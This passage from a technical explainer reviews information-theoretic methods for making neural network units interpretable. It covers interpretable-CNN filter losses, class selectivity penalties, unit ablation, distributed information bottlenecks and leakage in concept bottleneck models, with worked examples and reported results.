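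A concept's name can still mislead in early layers. In the second layer, the probabilities were only 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69. The images with the highest activation on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. Chen, Bei and Rudin consider this useful because it shows which simple features the layer uses to approximate an aeroplane, but they did not test whether people understood the units better. The method also names only one unit per concept. With seven concepts in a layer of 512 units, the other 505 are uncorrelated, but nothing aligns them with anything a person would recognise.

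*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes decorrelation here as a way to encourage independent concept representations. But zero correlation does not guarantee independence, as the edge units show. Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong for concepts that often occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest allowing correlations within groups of related units while keeping the groups uncorrelated.

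*SaliencyDecor* (2026), a more recent method, also works best with mild decorrelation. It combines whitening with training that aims for cleaner saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. Its accuracy peaked at 95.17% with a decorrelation weight of 0.001 and fell slightly at larger weights. The paper reports more reliable maps and higher accuracy, but clearer maps do not make any hidden unit easier to name, because a saliency map explains a prediction in terms of the input.

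## Rewarding a unit for signalling one thing

Penalties on dependence compare units with one another. The short-description hypothesis instead suggests a term that rewards units for being informative about a chosen target.

In the 1990s, Ryotaro Kamimura trained hidden neurons to carry more information about which input the network was receiving. His method rescales the neurons' activations for each input so that they add up to 1, and treats them as the probabilities that each neuron is the one that responds. If $J$ is the responding neuron and $S$ the input, the reward is

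$$I(J;S) = H(J) - H(J\mid S)$$

The reward is highest when exactly one neuron responds to each input and all the neurons respond equally often. With four neurons, the maximum is 2 bits, and each neuron responds to a different quarter of the inputs. But any division into equal quarters gives the same 2 bits, even one that nobody could describe.

InfoGAN, which Xi Chen, Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, rewards code units that another network can recover from the generated image. Its generator turns random noise and a few code units $c$ into an image $x$. A second network $Q$ sees only the image and estimates the code, and training raises a lower bound on the information between the two:

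$$I(c;x) \;\ge\; H(c) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c\mid x)\right]$$

This stops the generator from ignoring the code, but it doesn't determine what each unit controls. With the two fair bits from the section on latent codes, a generator whose first unit sets $A$ xor $B$ can get as high a reward as one whose first unit sets $A$.

### A filter that marks one location or none

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) aim to make each filter in a high layer of an image classifier respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, whereas an ordinary filter may respond to both the head and the legs. The ideal feature map for an interpretable filter has a single peak where the part is, or no activity if the part is absent.

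They describe this ideal with templates. For a map with $n \times n$ cells there are $n^2$ location templates, each centred on a different cell $\mu$, and one "absent" template. If $d$ is the distance from $\mu$ in steps along rows and columns, the location template has the value

$$\tau\,\max\left(1-\frac{\beta d}{n},\,-1\right)$$

in each cell. The absent template is $-\tau$ everywhere. To find how well a map fits a template, the method multiplies the two cell by cell and adds up the results. On a 14 × 14 map with $\beta = 4$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, a location template is positive up to three cells from its centre and reaches its minimum at seven. A second peak of equal height at least seven cells away therefore cancels the first peak's contribution to the fit.

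The next step turns fit into probability. For a feature map $x$ and a template $T$,

$$p(x\mid T) = \frac{e^{\text{fit}(x,T)}}{Z_T}$$

where $Z_T$ is the sum of the numerators over all the training images. The filter loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates:

$$L_f = -I(X;T) = -\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}$$

These probabilities come from the templates because there are no measured part locations. The loss therefore reflects how clearly each map matches one template, which may differ from the filter's information about any real part. The published settings give all $n^2+1$ templates equal prior probability.

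Since a template says both whether the part is present and where it is, the loss splits into

$$L_f = -H(T) + H(\text{present or absent}\mid X) + \sum_x p(x,\text{present})\,H(\text{location}\mid x,\text{present})$$

The first term is constant. The second is the category uncertainty, meaning the doubt about whether the image contains the filter's part, and so whether it belongs to the filter's category. The third is the spatial uncertainty, the doubt about where the part is. Minimising the loss reduces both. Here are some invented probabilities for a 2 × 2 map, which has four locations:

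| Feature map | P(absent) | P(each location) | Category uncertainty | Spatial uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear peak | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Clearly no part | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two equal peaks | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One faint peak | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two faint peaks | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
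| Fits every template equally | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 1.60 bits | 2.32 bits |

The two faint peaks have only half a bit of spatial uncertainty because location matters only if the part is present. Subtracting the average total from $H(T) = \log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits gives the mutual information. A dead filter, which never activates on any image, belongs in the last row because all templates fit its maps equally well. Its mutual information is zero, which is the worst possible score.

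The loss also depends on how strong the activations are. Suppose a filter has a single peak on each of four images, in a different cell each time, and is silent on a fifth. If each peak has a fit of 1 with its own template, the information is 0.45 bits. Tripling all the activations raises it to 1.85 bits, although the filter still peaks in the same cells. Training can therefore lower the loss partly by making activations larger.

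To save computation, training uses only one template for each image. It assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. If an image belongs to that category, training pulls the filter's map towards the template centred on the strongest activation. Otherwise, it pulls the map towards the absent template. The method therefore needs category labels but not part labels. Nobody chooses which part a filter will mark, and the part may have no name, as with a region joining the head and neck.

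*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, explicitly assumes that each image contains only one object and that different categories do not share parts. It restricts the loss to high layers because filters in low layers usually respond to textures.

### Gains in part interpretability and changes in accuracy

Zhang, Wu and Zhu tested the loss on AlexNet and three networks of the VGG family. They loaded convolutional weights pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet images, applied the loss to the top convolutional layer, and added another convolutional layer with the same loss above it. They then continued training on photographs of animals. They left out residual networks because skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, usually mix the patterns of different filters in one map.

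Their measure of part interpretability adapts the overlap score from Network Dissection, but applies it to each image separately and raises the threshold from 0.04 to 0.2. A filter's score is the share of images in which it passes this threshold for its best part, among those that contain the part. On the six animals in the Pascal VOC Part dataset, Zhang and colleagues found the following changes from the ordinary network to the one with the filter loss:

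| Network | Part interpretability, single category | Accuracy, single category | Accuracy, six categories (softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.40% → 93.93% | not reported |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.66% → 95.39% | 89.71% → 91.60% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.82% → 94.17% | 81.93% → 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.74% → 95.47% | 78.15% → 86.13% |

In the single-category tests, each network learned to tell one kind of animal from other images. Part interpretability rose on average in all four networks, but accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%.

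When a network had to choose among six animals, accuracy rose instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with clearer meanings early in training made later learning easier. However, the improvement may come partly from an extra convolutional layer that the modified networks had and the original networks in the accuracy comparison seem to have lacked.

They also report gains with thirty categories, for instance from 96.73% to 97.99% for VGG-M, but these figures average thirty yes-or-no decisions per image. A network that always answered "no" would score 96.7%, barely less than the ordinary VGG-M.

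In the extended paper, Zhang and colleagues also used the strongest activation of a single filter to decide whether an image showed a bird. Average accuracy rose from 72.1% for filters in the original VGG-16 to 82.4% for those in the modified version. Individual filters thus became more useful, even though the whole network had become less accurate at this kind of task. The researchers also found that the modified networks were somewhat easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make the network err. For VGG-M, the average distortion needed fell from 0.00302 to 0.00243.

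Zhang and colleagues also named the filters of some networks by hand. In the network for cats, 56% of the named filters responded to eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. Each of these filters may be easy for a person to interpret, but together they cover only a small part of the animal. The loss is calculated separately for each filter, so two filters that mark the same part both earn the full reward. This differs from methods that give a neuron separate goals for several types of input, including its neighbours' activity.

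### Separating the loss from the mask

The modified networks contain a second new component, a mask. For each image, it finds the strongest cell in a filter's map, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and sets negative values to zero. This leaves activity only around that cell, within three cells of it on a 14 × 14 map.

Zhang and colleagues measured part interpretability after applying the mask. The mask removes a filter's response to a cat's legs whenever its response to the head is stronger, so the overlap with the head can improve even if the filter has not changed. The ordinary networks had no mask. Neither paper reports the part interpretability of a network with the mask but without the information loss, which is needed to find how much the loss contributed.

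The extended paper does include this comparison for another measure, location instability, which uses only the position of a filter's strongest activation. For each filter, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from that position to a landmark such as the head, divided it by the image diagonal, and computed the standard deviation across images. A filter that always marks the shoulder should have a fairly constant distance to the head, so lower values are better. Applying the mask to a finished map cannot by itself improve this score, because the strongest cell stays the strongest.

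These are the averages for the top layer on the Pascal VOC animals:

| Network | Original | With an extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the mask. Adding the filter loss changed the result by at most 0.002, and for VGG-16 it made the result slightly worse. One likely reason is that the mask below the top layer has already reduced that layer's input maps to single peaks, which restricts where its filters can respond.

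The loss had a clearer effect in the lower of the two modified layers. In VGG-16, location instability there was 0.139 without either component, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both. On the thirty animal categories of another dataset, it was 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118, respectively. The loss therefore reduced instability more than the mask did in this layer, although the total reduction was much smaller than in the top layer on the Pascal VOC animals.

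Zhang and colleagues also computed the share of each filter's activation that fell inside the mask's window before masking. For VGG-16 on the Pascal VOC animals, this share was 0.370 with the mask alone and 0.566 with both the mask and the loss. Since the templates reward activity near the peak and penalise it elsewhere, the increase shows that the optimisation worked, but it does not show that the peak marks the same part in different images.

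The loss also made filters more specific to one category. In the six-category VGG-16 with separate yes-or-no outputs, the average peak activation on a filter's own category rose from 40.5 without the loss to 948.9 with it. On other categories it rose from 12.9 to 81.5, so the ratio of own-category to other-category activation went from about 3 to about 12. The overall increase in activation fits the way the loss rewards strength. In VGG-M the ratio rose from about 3 to about 14, but in VGG-S only from 2.3 to 3.1.

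The filter loss thus made activation more concentrated and more specific to a category. Part interpretability rose from 0.495 to 0.770 with the loss, the mask and the extra layer together, so the evidence does not establish how much of the increase came from the loss.

### Rewarding or punishing class selectivity

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the more basic idea of making units respond to one class. They average a unit's activation over its feature map and then over the images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean for all the other classes, the selectivity index is

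$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

The index is not an information measure, because it uses only averages. An alternative that does come from information theory is Kullback–Leibler selectivity, which Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) proposed in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. It is the largest divergence, over all classes $y$, between the unit's distribution for that class and its overall distribution:

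$$\max_y D\big(p(z\mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Averaging these divergences over the classes, instead of taking the largest, gives the mutual information with the class label. The three measures can disagree strongly. Here they are for binary units and ten equally common classes:

| When the unit is on | Selectivity index | Information about the class | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every image of one class | 1.00 | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits |
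| For every image of five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| For 1% of the images of one class | 1.00 | 0.003 bits | 0.02 bits |

The index and KL selectivity both score the one-class unit higher than the five-class unit, while mutual information ranks them the other way round. But the index gives a perfect score to a unit that hardly ever responds and is nearly useless for identifying the class. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that training could exploit this.

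They added the average index to the loss with a weight $\alpha$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one punishes it. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. The networks were a ResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and a ResNet20 and a VGG16-like network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies with different random seeds for each setting. Lowering selectivity had these effects:

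| Network | Selectivity compared with ordinary training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.57% → 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 → 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. ResNet18 was already significantly less accurate at the smallest weight, $\alpha = 0.1$, and its accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. ResNet20 lost 5% by $\alpha = 0.7$.

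A network might remain selective despite the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the rotation that made its axes as selective as possible. In most layers, stronger penalties also reduced this maximum selectivity, so the networks had not merely moved their selectivity to other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, the maximum was about the same at every penalty strength. Class information in these layers, which are close to the output, apparently remained available in combinations of units even when single units showed less of it.

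They also considered whether rewarding selectivity harmed accuracy only by disabling units. Many units in ResNet20 stopped responding. A leaky activation function, which keeps a small gradient for negative inputs, made all of them respond again, but accuracy still collapsed when the selectivity reward had a large weight. Units that respond to very few images could not explain the damage either, because at $\alpha = 0.7$ most units still responded to more than 80% of the images.

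These results are strong evidence that image classifiers can work well without class-selective units. They are weaker evidence about readability, which Leavitt and Morcos did not measure. A unit that detects wheels would respond to both cars and lorries. If it were always on for these two classes and off for the other eight in CIFAR-10, its index would be 0.8. A unit that detected only cars could score 1, but a person could name either unit just as easily. In an early layer, a clear detector of vertical edges might respond to every class and have an index near 0. Readable units can therefore survive a penalty on class selectivity and be destroyed by a reward for it.

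### Why the two experiments differ

The filter loss and the selectivity term both make units more specific to one class, yet the filter-loss networks gained accuracy in the six-category tests, while rewarding selectivity always reduced it. The experiments differ in many ways:

| | Filter loss | Selectivity term |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | One location or none, for one category | A higher average response to one class |
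| Layers | Top convolutional layer and one added above it | All convolutional layers, or only the first or last three |
| Starting weights | Mostly pretrained on ImageNet | Random |
| Networks | AlexNet and three VGG networks | Two ResNets and a VGG16-like network |
| Task | One animal against other images, or 6 or 30 animals | 10 or 200 classes |
| Other changes | A mask and an extra layer | None |

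In the single-category tests the experiments agree, since the filter-loss networks also lost accuracy. The conflict concerns the tests with several categories.

The choice of layers may explain part of the conflict. Early layers compute general features that many classes share, so forcing them to serve one class should do more damage than doing the same in later layers. Leavitt and Morcos found some support for this. Penalising selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and barely affected ResNet20's. Penalising it in the last three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point and reduced ResNet20's. But rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers still reduced accuracy immediately in both networks, so the choice of layers cannot explain the whole conflict.

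The number of classes may matter too. A layer with 512 filters has about 85 for each of six animals, but fewer than three for each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to lose some accuracy when there are many categories, because each would have only a few filters. But the number of classes doesn't explain why the VGG16-like network became less accurate when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity, since it had wide upper layers and only ten classes.

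Pretraining is another possible cause. The filter-loss networks started with general features learned from ImageNet, which were then adapted to a smaller animal dataset. A strong constraint may reduce overfitting in that situation, regardless of how it affects the meaning of the filters. The mask could have the same effect, because it prevents the classifier from using activity far from a filter's peak. Neither paper on the filter loss reports repeated runs of the accuracy tests, so chance may also have contributed.

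A direct test would compare four versions of the same pretrained network: one with the mask, one with the filter loss, one with both, and one with neither. All four would need the same number of layers and several random seeds. Replacing the filter loss with the selectivity term in the same network would then show whether the difference comes from the reward itself or from the training conditions.

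### Removing informative units after training

Another way to study informative units is to remove them from a trained network. Amjad, Liu and Geiger did this with fully connected networks for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They reduced every hidden unit's activation to on or off and computed its entropy, its mutual information with the class, and its KL selectivity. They ranked the units by each measure and zeroed more and more of them, starting from either end of the ranking. They averaged results over 50 networks for the two simpler datasets and 35 for CIFAR-10.

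They removed many units together because networks are often redundant. If two units always carry the same information, removing either one may do little harm even when that information is essential.

When units were ranked across the whole network in the digit networks trained with dropout, removing those with the least information about the class did much more damage than removing units at random. Amjad and colleagues attributed this to a difference between layers. Units in the first hidden layer generally carry less information about the class than units in the second, so the procedure removed almost the entire first layer before it reached the second. The second layer could not work without the general features that the first had supplied.

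Within a single layer, the relation usually reversed. In networks with ReLU activation functions, which set negative values to zero, removing the most informative or most selective units generally did the most harm. This pattern was weaker in networks with sigmoid activation functions or batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues describe the reversal as Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They advise against comparing units' informativeness or selectivity scores across layers.

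Because units were redundant, a high score also did not mean that the network needed that particular unit. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 250 of the 500 units had to be removed before the network lost its ability to classify, but 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Conversely, two units can be individually uninformative and still determine the class together, as when the class depends on whether they differ. Rewarding each unit for its own information would not favour such a pair.

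Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's importance. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment on AlexNet in which removing the ten most informative units for a class reduced detection of that class by more than 40% on average but had a much smaller effect on overall accuracy.

The results within layers can be reconciled with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who made networks less selective without harming them, because the experiments test different things. Removing a unit tests whether a finished network relies on it, while penalising selectivity during training tests whether a network could have learned to do without selective units. A network may depend on such units only because the rest of it developed around them. The training experiment is more relevant to designing a reward, since a reward also acts while the network can still adapt.

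### Scoring single neurons in a newer model

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses mutual information to look for readable neurons in TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables. The title refers to hypothetical neurons that respond to a single concept, such as one's grandmother. The paper leaves the model's training unchanged. Its data come from emergency departments, and its concepts are groups of diagnosis codes.

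For each concept, the model's neurons are ranked by mutual information. A neuron's surprisal for that concept is minus the natural logarithm of the share of neurons that score at least as high, so the top neuron out of 2,304 gets $\ln 2304 = 7.74$. Its selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts.

Because the score uses ranks, every concept has a top-ranked neuron, even if no neuron carries much information about it. Selectivity also depends on how many concepts the researchers include, and Knauer and Rodner point out that small sets tend to give higher values. A neuron that ranks first for one concept and exactly in the middle for nine others has a selectivity of 0.55. With only two others, its selectivity would be 0.85.

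The highest selectivity they found was 0.73. They tested the best combination of surprisal and selectivity on each of four prediction tasks, and the result was statistically significant on two. They conclude that moderately selective neurons can arise without special training, but they found no true grandmother cells.

Even the most selective neuron is hard to interpret. This neuron, in the last layer of the model that predicted transfers to intensive care, best matched the concept of congenital malformations and chromosomal abnormalities. Among patients with such a diagnosis, the inputs that carried the most information about its activity were earlier admissions to intensive care, heart rate and an underactive thyroid. A doctor would be unlikely to guess the concept from those three inputs alone.

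## Limiting the information that units take from the input

Under the short-description hypothesis, a readable unit signals a target and carries little other information. Rewarding units for signalling a target addresses only the first property, so the second requires a limit on the information that a unit takes from the input.

### One bottleneck for a whole layer

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. It seeks a representation $U$ that predicts a target $Y$ while keeping as little information as possible about the input $X$. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, write the loss as

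$$L_{\text{IB}} = \beta\, I(U;X) - I(U;Y)$$

At $\beta = 0$, $U$ can keep all the information in the input. As $\beta$ rises, only the bits that help most with the prediction are worth keeping, until eventually none are. In practice, training replaces the first term with the fixed-prior upper bound and the second with the cross-entropy of the prediction.

If $U$ is a whole hidden layer, the objective limits how many bits the layer carries but not how they are distributed among its units. Mixing the units reversibly leaves both terms of the objective unchanged, as with rotated latent codes. The noise in a practical bottleneck can favour some axes, as it does in a VAE, but nothing ensures that those axes correspond to anything a person could name.

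The information that $U$ keeps can also reveal very little. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, $A$ and $B$, and the target is 1 exactly when they differ. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the best $U$ is a copy of the target, which adds $\beta$ to the loss and subtracts 1. Inspecting $U$ then shows the network's answer but not which inputs produced it. Murphy and Bassett attribute this problem to the position of the bottleneck. It comes after the network has combined the parts of the input, so $U$ can depend on them in an arbitrarily complicated way without extra penalty. When the input fully determines the output, raising $\beta$ mostly produces noisier versions of the same accurate prediction.

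### A separate bottleneck for each input feature

The distributed information bottleneck moves the limit to an earlier point. Each input feature $X_i$ has its own encoder, which turns it into a noisy representation $U_i$. Only then does another network combine these representations to predict the target. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DIB}} = \beta \sum_i D\big(p(u_i\mid x_i)\,\|\,r(u_i)\big) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y\mid u_1,\dots,u_n)\right]$$

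where $r$ is the standard normal prior and $q$ is the network's prediction. For the two fair bits, the network now has to pay for both $A$ and $B$ to gain one bit about the target. If the penalty measured mutual information exactly, the best solution would keep both bits in full when $\beta$ is below 0.5 and discard both when it is higher. Their disappearance at the same point tells a reader that they matter equally and suggests that neither is useful without the other. It does not reveal that the rule is "$A$ and $B$ differ".

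One training run can cover the entire range of $\beta$. It starts with almost no penalty, so that the network can learn the task, and then raises $\beta$ until the network takes no information from the input. Each stage gives a point on a curve of total bits against prediction error, and the KL terms for the individual features show how those bits are divided among them.

Murphy and Bassett tested this on a circuit with ten binary inputs, one binary output, and AND, OR and XOR gates between them. As $\beta$ rose, the network first dropped inputs 4 and 5. Later it relied only on inputs 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and finally on input 3 alone, which reaches the output through the fewest gates. They then computed how much information every possible subset of inputs carries about the output. Each subset the network had settled on during the sweep was the most informative of its size. A single run had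 therefore found subsets that normally require a search through 1,023 candidates.

The results depend on how the researcher divides the input. In another experiment, the network predicted the colour at each position in the *Mona Lisa*. With separate bottlenecks for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, the picture broke into increasingly coarse blocks, and the network retained vertical information longer than horizontal. Murphy and Bassett also described each position by its projections onto six axes and by its distances to four points, and these descriptions produced different series of approximations. A single bottleneck for the whole position also degraded the picture but revealed much less about how colour depended on position. The method therefore requires input features that already mean something to the reader.

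### What the curve shows about tabular data

Tables of data usually meet this requirement because their columns have names. In *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, Murphy and Bassett (2022) applied the distributed bottleneck to several tables, including Bikeshare, where the task is to predict the number of bicycles rented from 12 facts about the date, time and weather.

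They also plotted how distinguishable each feature's values were in the network's representation, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 if two values have identical noisy representations and 0 if the representations never overlap. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, the coefficient is $e^{-\Delta^2/8\sigma^2}$. For example, means of 1 and −1 give a coefficient of 0.61 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.14 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

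With about two bits in total, the Bikeshare network distinguished commuting times, the middle of the night, and the rest of the day. It also separated hot weather from cold but did not use the season or whether it was a working day. With four bits, it used the working-day feature and distinguished the morning commute from the evening one. With eight and sixteen bits, it distinguished nearly every hour and separated winter from the warmer seasons. A reader can follow these changes without understanding the network's later layers.

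However, the plots show only which values the network can distinguish, not how it uses the distinction. For example, a reader can see that the network separates morning from evening, but not which has more rentals. Murphy and Bassett warn that people may read too much into the plots, partly because one bit can be a partial blurring of many values as well as a clean yes-or-no split. They did not test how well people understood the plots.

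They claim that the method "gains interpretability without sacrificing predictive accuracy". Their comparison covers five datasets. NAM adds up a separate effect for each feature, and NODE-GA²M also allows interactions between pairs of features. LassoNet, NODE and the distributed bottleneck allow any interaction.

| Method | Bikeshare, error (lower is better) | Wine quality, error (lower is better) | MIMIC-II, AUC (higher is better) | MIMIC-III, AUC (higher is better) | Microsoft search ranking, error (lower is better) |
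|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 0.591 |
| NODE-GA²M | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 0.562 |
| LassoNet | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4% | 79.4% | 0.567 |
| NODE | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3% | 82.8% | 0.557 |
| Distributed bottleneck | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9% | 80.2% | 0.579 |

The two MIMIC datasets contain hospital records. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The distributed bottleneck had the best result on Wine and MIMIC-II, although its lead on MIMIC-II was smaller than the variation between runs. NODE did better on the other three datasets, and on MIMIC-III even NAM, which allows no interactions, did better. Murphy and Bassett call their method's performance on several datasets "only middling".

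These figures only partly test the claim, because they compare different kinds of model. A direct test would train the same network with and without the bottlenecks. The claim is most plausible when $\beta$ is close to zero and the bottlenecks restrict very little. The four-bit version of the Bikeshare model is much easier to describe, but it performed only about as well as the additive models, whose error was around 100, more than twice the distributed bottleneck's best result of 38.0.

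### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The distributed bottleneck is less helpful for photographs, because a single pixel has no useful meaning. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead has named units inside the network. One part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the image, such as "black wings", and another predicts the label, such as the species of bird, from those concept units. Training uses labels for the concepts as well as for the final output. The model resembles concept whitening, except that its label predictor takes input only from the concept units.

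Designers can train the two parts jointly, one after the other, or independently. A soft model passes on continuous concept scores, whereas a hard model first rounds each score to yes or no. A user can also intervene by correcting a concept, and the model then makes a new prediction.

Concept leakage is information in a concept unit beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose there are four equally common species, and the unit for "black wings" gives every bird of a species the same score:

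| Species | Black wings | Long beak | Score of the "black wings" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.6 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.4 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is always right about the wings. But its exact score identifies the species, so it carries 2 bits about the label, while the true concept carries 1. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that high concept accuracy does not rule out leakage.

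Leakage can also spoil an intervention. Suppose the unit gives a bird of species 2 a score of 0.4, and a user corrects "black wings" to yes, which the model has to turn into a number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that concept bottleneck models usually use the 95th percentile of the unit's activations. In this example that is 0.9, so the label predictor wrongly answers "species 1" even though the user's correction was right.

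Researchers measure leakage in several ways, which can give different results. Let $C$ be the true concepts and $\hat C$ the concept units. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$, the information that the units give about the label when all the true concepts are known. This is 1 bit if "black wings" is the only concept, but 0 if "long beak" is also on the list, because the two true concepts together determine the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores each unit separately. One of its scores depends on the difference $I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)$, which is 1 bit here whether or not "long beak" is on the list. Another measures the extra information that a unit carries about a different concept, which is also 1 bit for the "black wings" unit because its output reveals the length of the beak.

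Two further scores, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2023, also concern information about other concepts. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, define the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) as

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat C,C)-\pi(C,C)\rVert_F$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, and each entry of $\pi$ is the AUC for predicting one concept from one unit or one true concept label. The score combines the differences between the two matrices as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the bird example, a flexible predictor recovers "long beak" from the "black wings" unit with an AUC of 1, while the true wing label gives an AUC of 0.5. If the "long beak" unit is clean, the OIS is 0.5. Because the formula squares the differences, a unit that predicts its own concept badly also raises the score.

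The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures information spread over several units. For each concept, it removes the units most closely related to that concept and tests how well the remaining units predict the concept. A score of 0.5 means they do no better than chance. Neither OIS nor NIS detects information about anything outside the list of concepts.

### Two penalties on concept units

Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information that the concept units carry about the input. If $Z$ is the layer before the concept units, their objective is to maximise

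$$I(Z;\hat C) + I(\hat C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;\hat C)$$

The classifier bound described earlier replaces the first two terms with cross-entropies. It gives $H(Y)-\text{CE}_{\text{label}}$ for the label and $H(\hat C)-\text{CE}_{\text{concept}}$ for the concepts. Treating the entropies as constants and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

$$L = \text{CE}_{\text{label}} + \text{CE}_{\text{concept}} + \beta\, I(X;\hat C)$$

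The concept units are noisy Gaussians, like the latent units of a VAE. The estimator-based version of the penalty averages $\log p(\hat c\mid x)-\log p(\hat c)$, using other training images to approximate $p(\hat c)$. A second, bound-based version replaces this explicit information term with a reward for the entropy of the concept units. In the implementation, the entropy reduces to the sum of the logarithms of the units' standard deviations, so this version encourages noisier units.

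The step from the objective to the loss changes what training rewards. If $Z$ is a fixed function of the image, then $I(Z;\hat C)$ and $I(X;\hat C)$ are equal, and the objective contains $(1-\beta)\,I(X;\hat C)$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Galliamov and colleagues used, the objective would reward information about the input. The concept term in the practical loss instead compares the units with the true concept labels, so it rewards only information about those labels.

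Almudévar and colleagues penalise each unit separately, and only for information beyond its own concept. Their target is $I(\hat C_j;X\mid C_j)$, what the unit still reveals about the image once its true concept is known. They bound it from above by

$$\mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(\hat c_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(\hat c_j\mid c_j)\big)$$

This is the fixed-prior penalty with a different prior for each value of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the priors are Gaussians with means of 3 and −3. Since the units and the priors all have a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between the unit's mean and the prior's mean. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly training pulls the unit's mean towards 3 for birds with black wings and towards −3 for all others.

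Suppose two equally common species with black wings have means of 4 and 2. Relative to the target of 3, these means match the earlier two-input example with $\sigma = 1$, so the penalty is 0.72 bits and the unit leaks 0.49 bits about the species. Moving both means to 3 removes both the penalty and the leakage, and the unit still signals black wings. Intervening on the unit also becomes straightforward, because 3 is its normal value for "yes".

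The two penalties differ in what they count. A unit's information about the input splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(X;\hat C_j) = I(\hat C_j;C_j) + I(\hat C_j;X\mid C_j)$$

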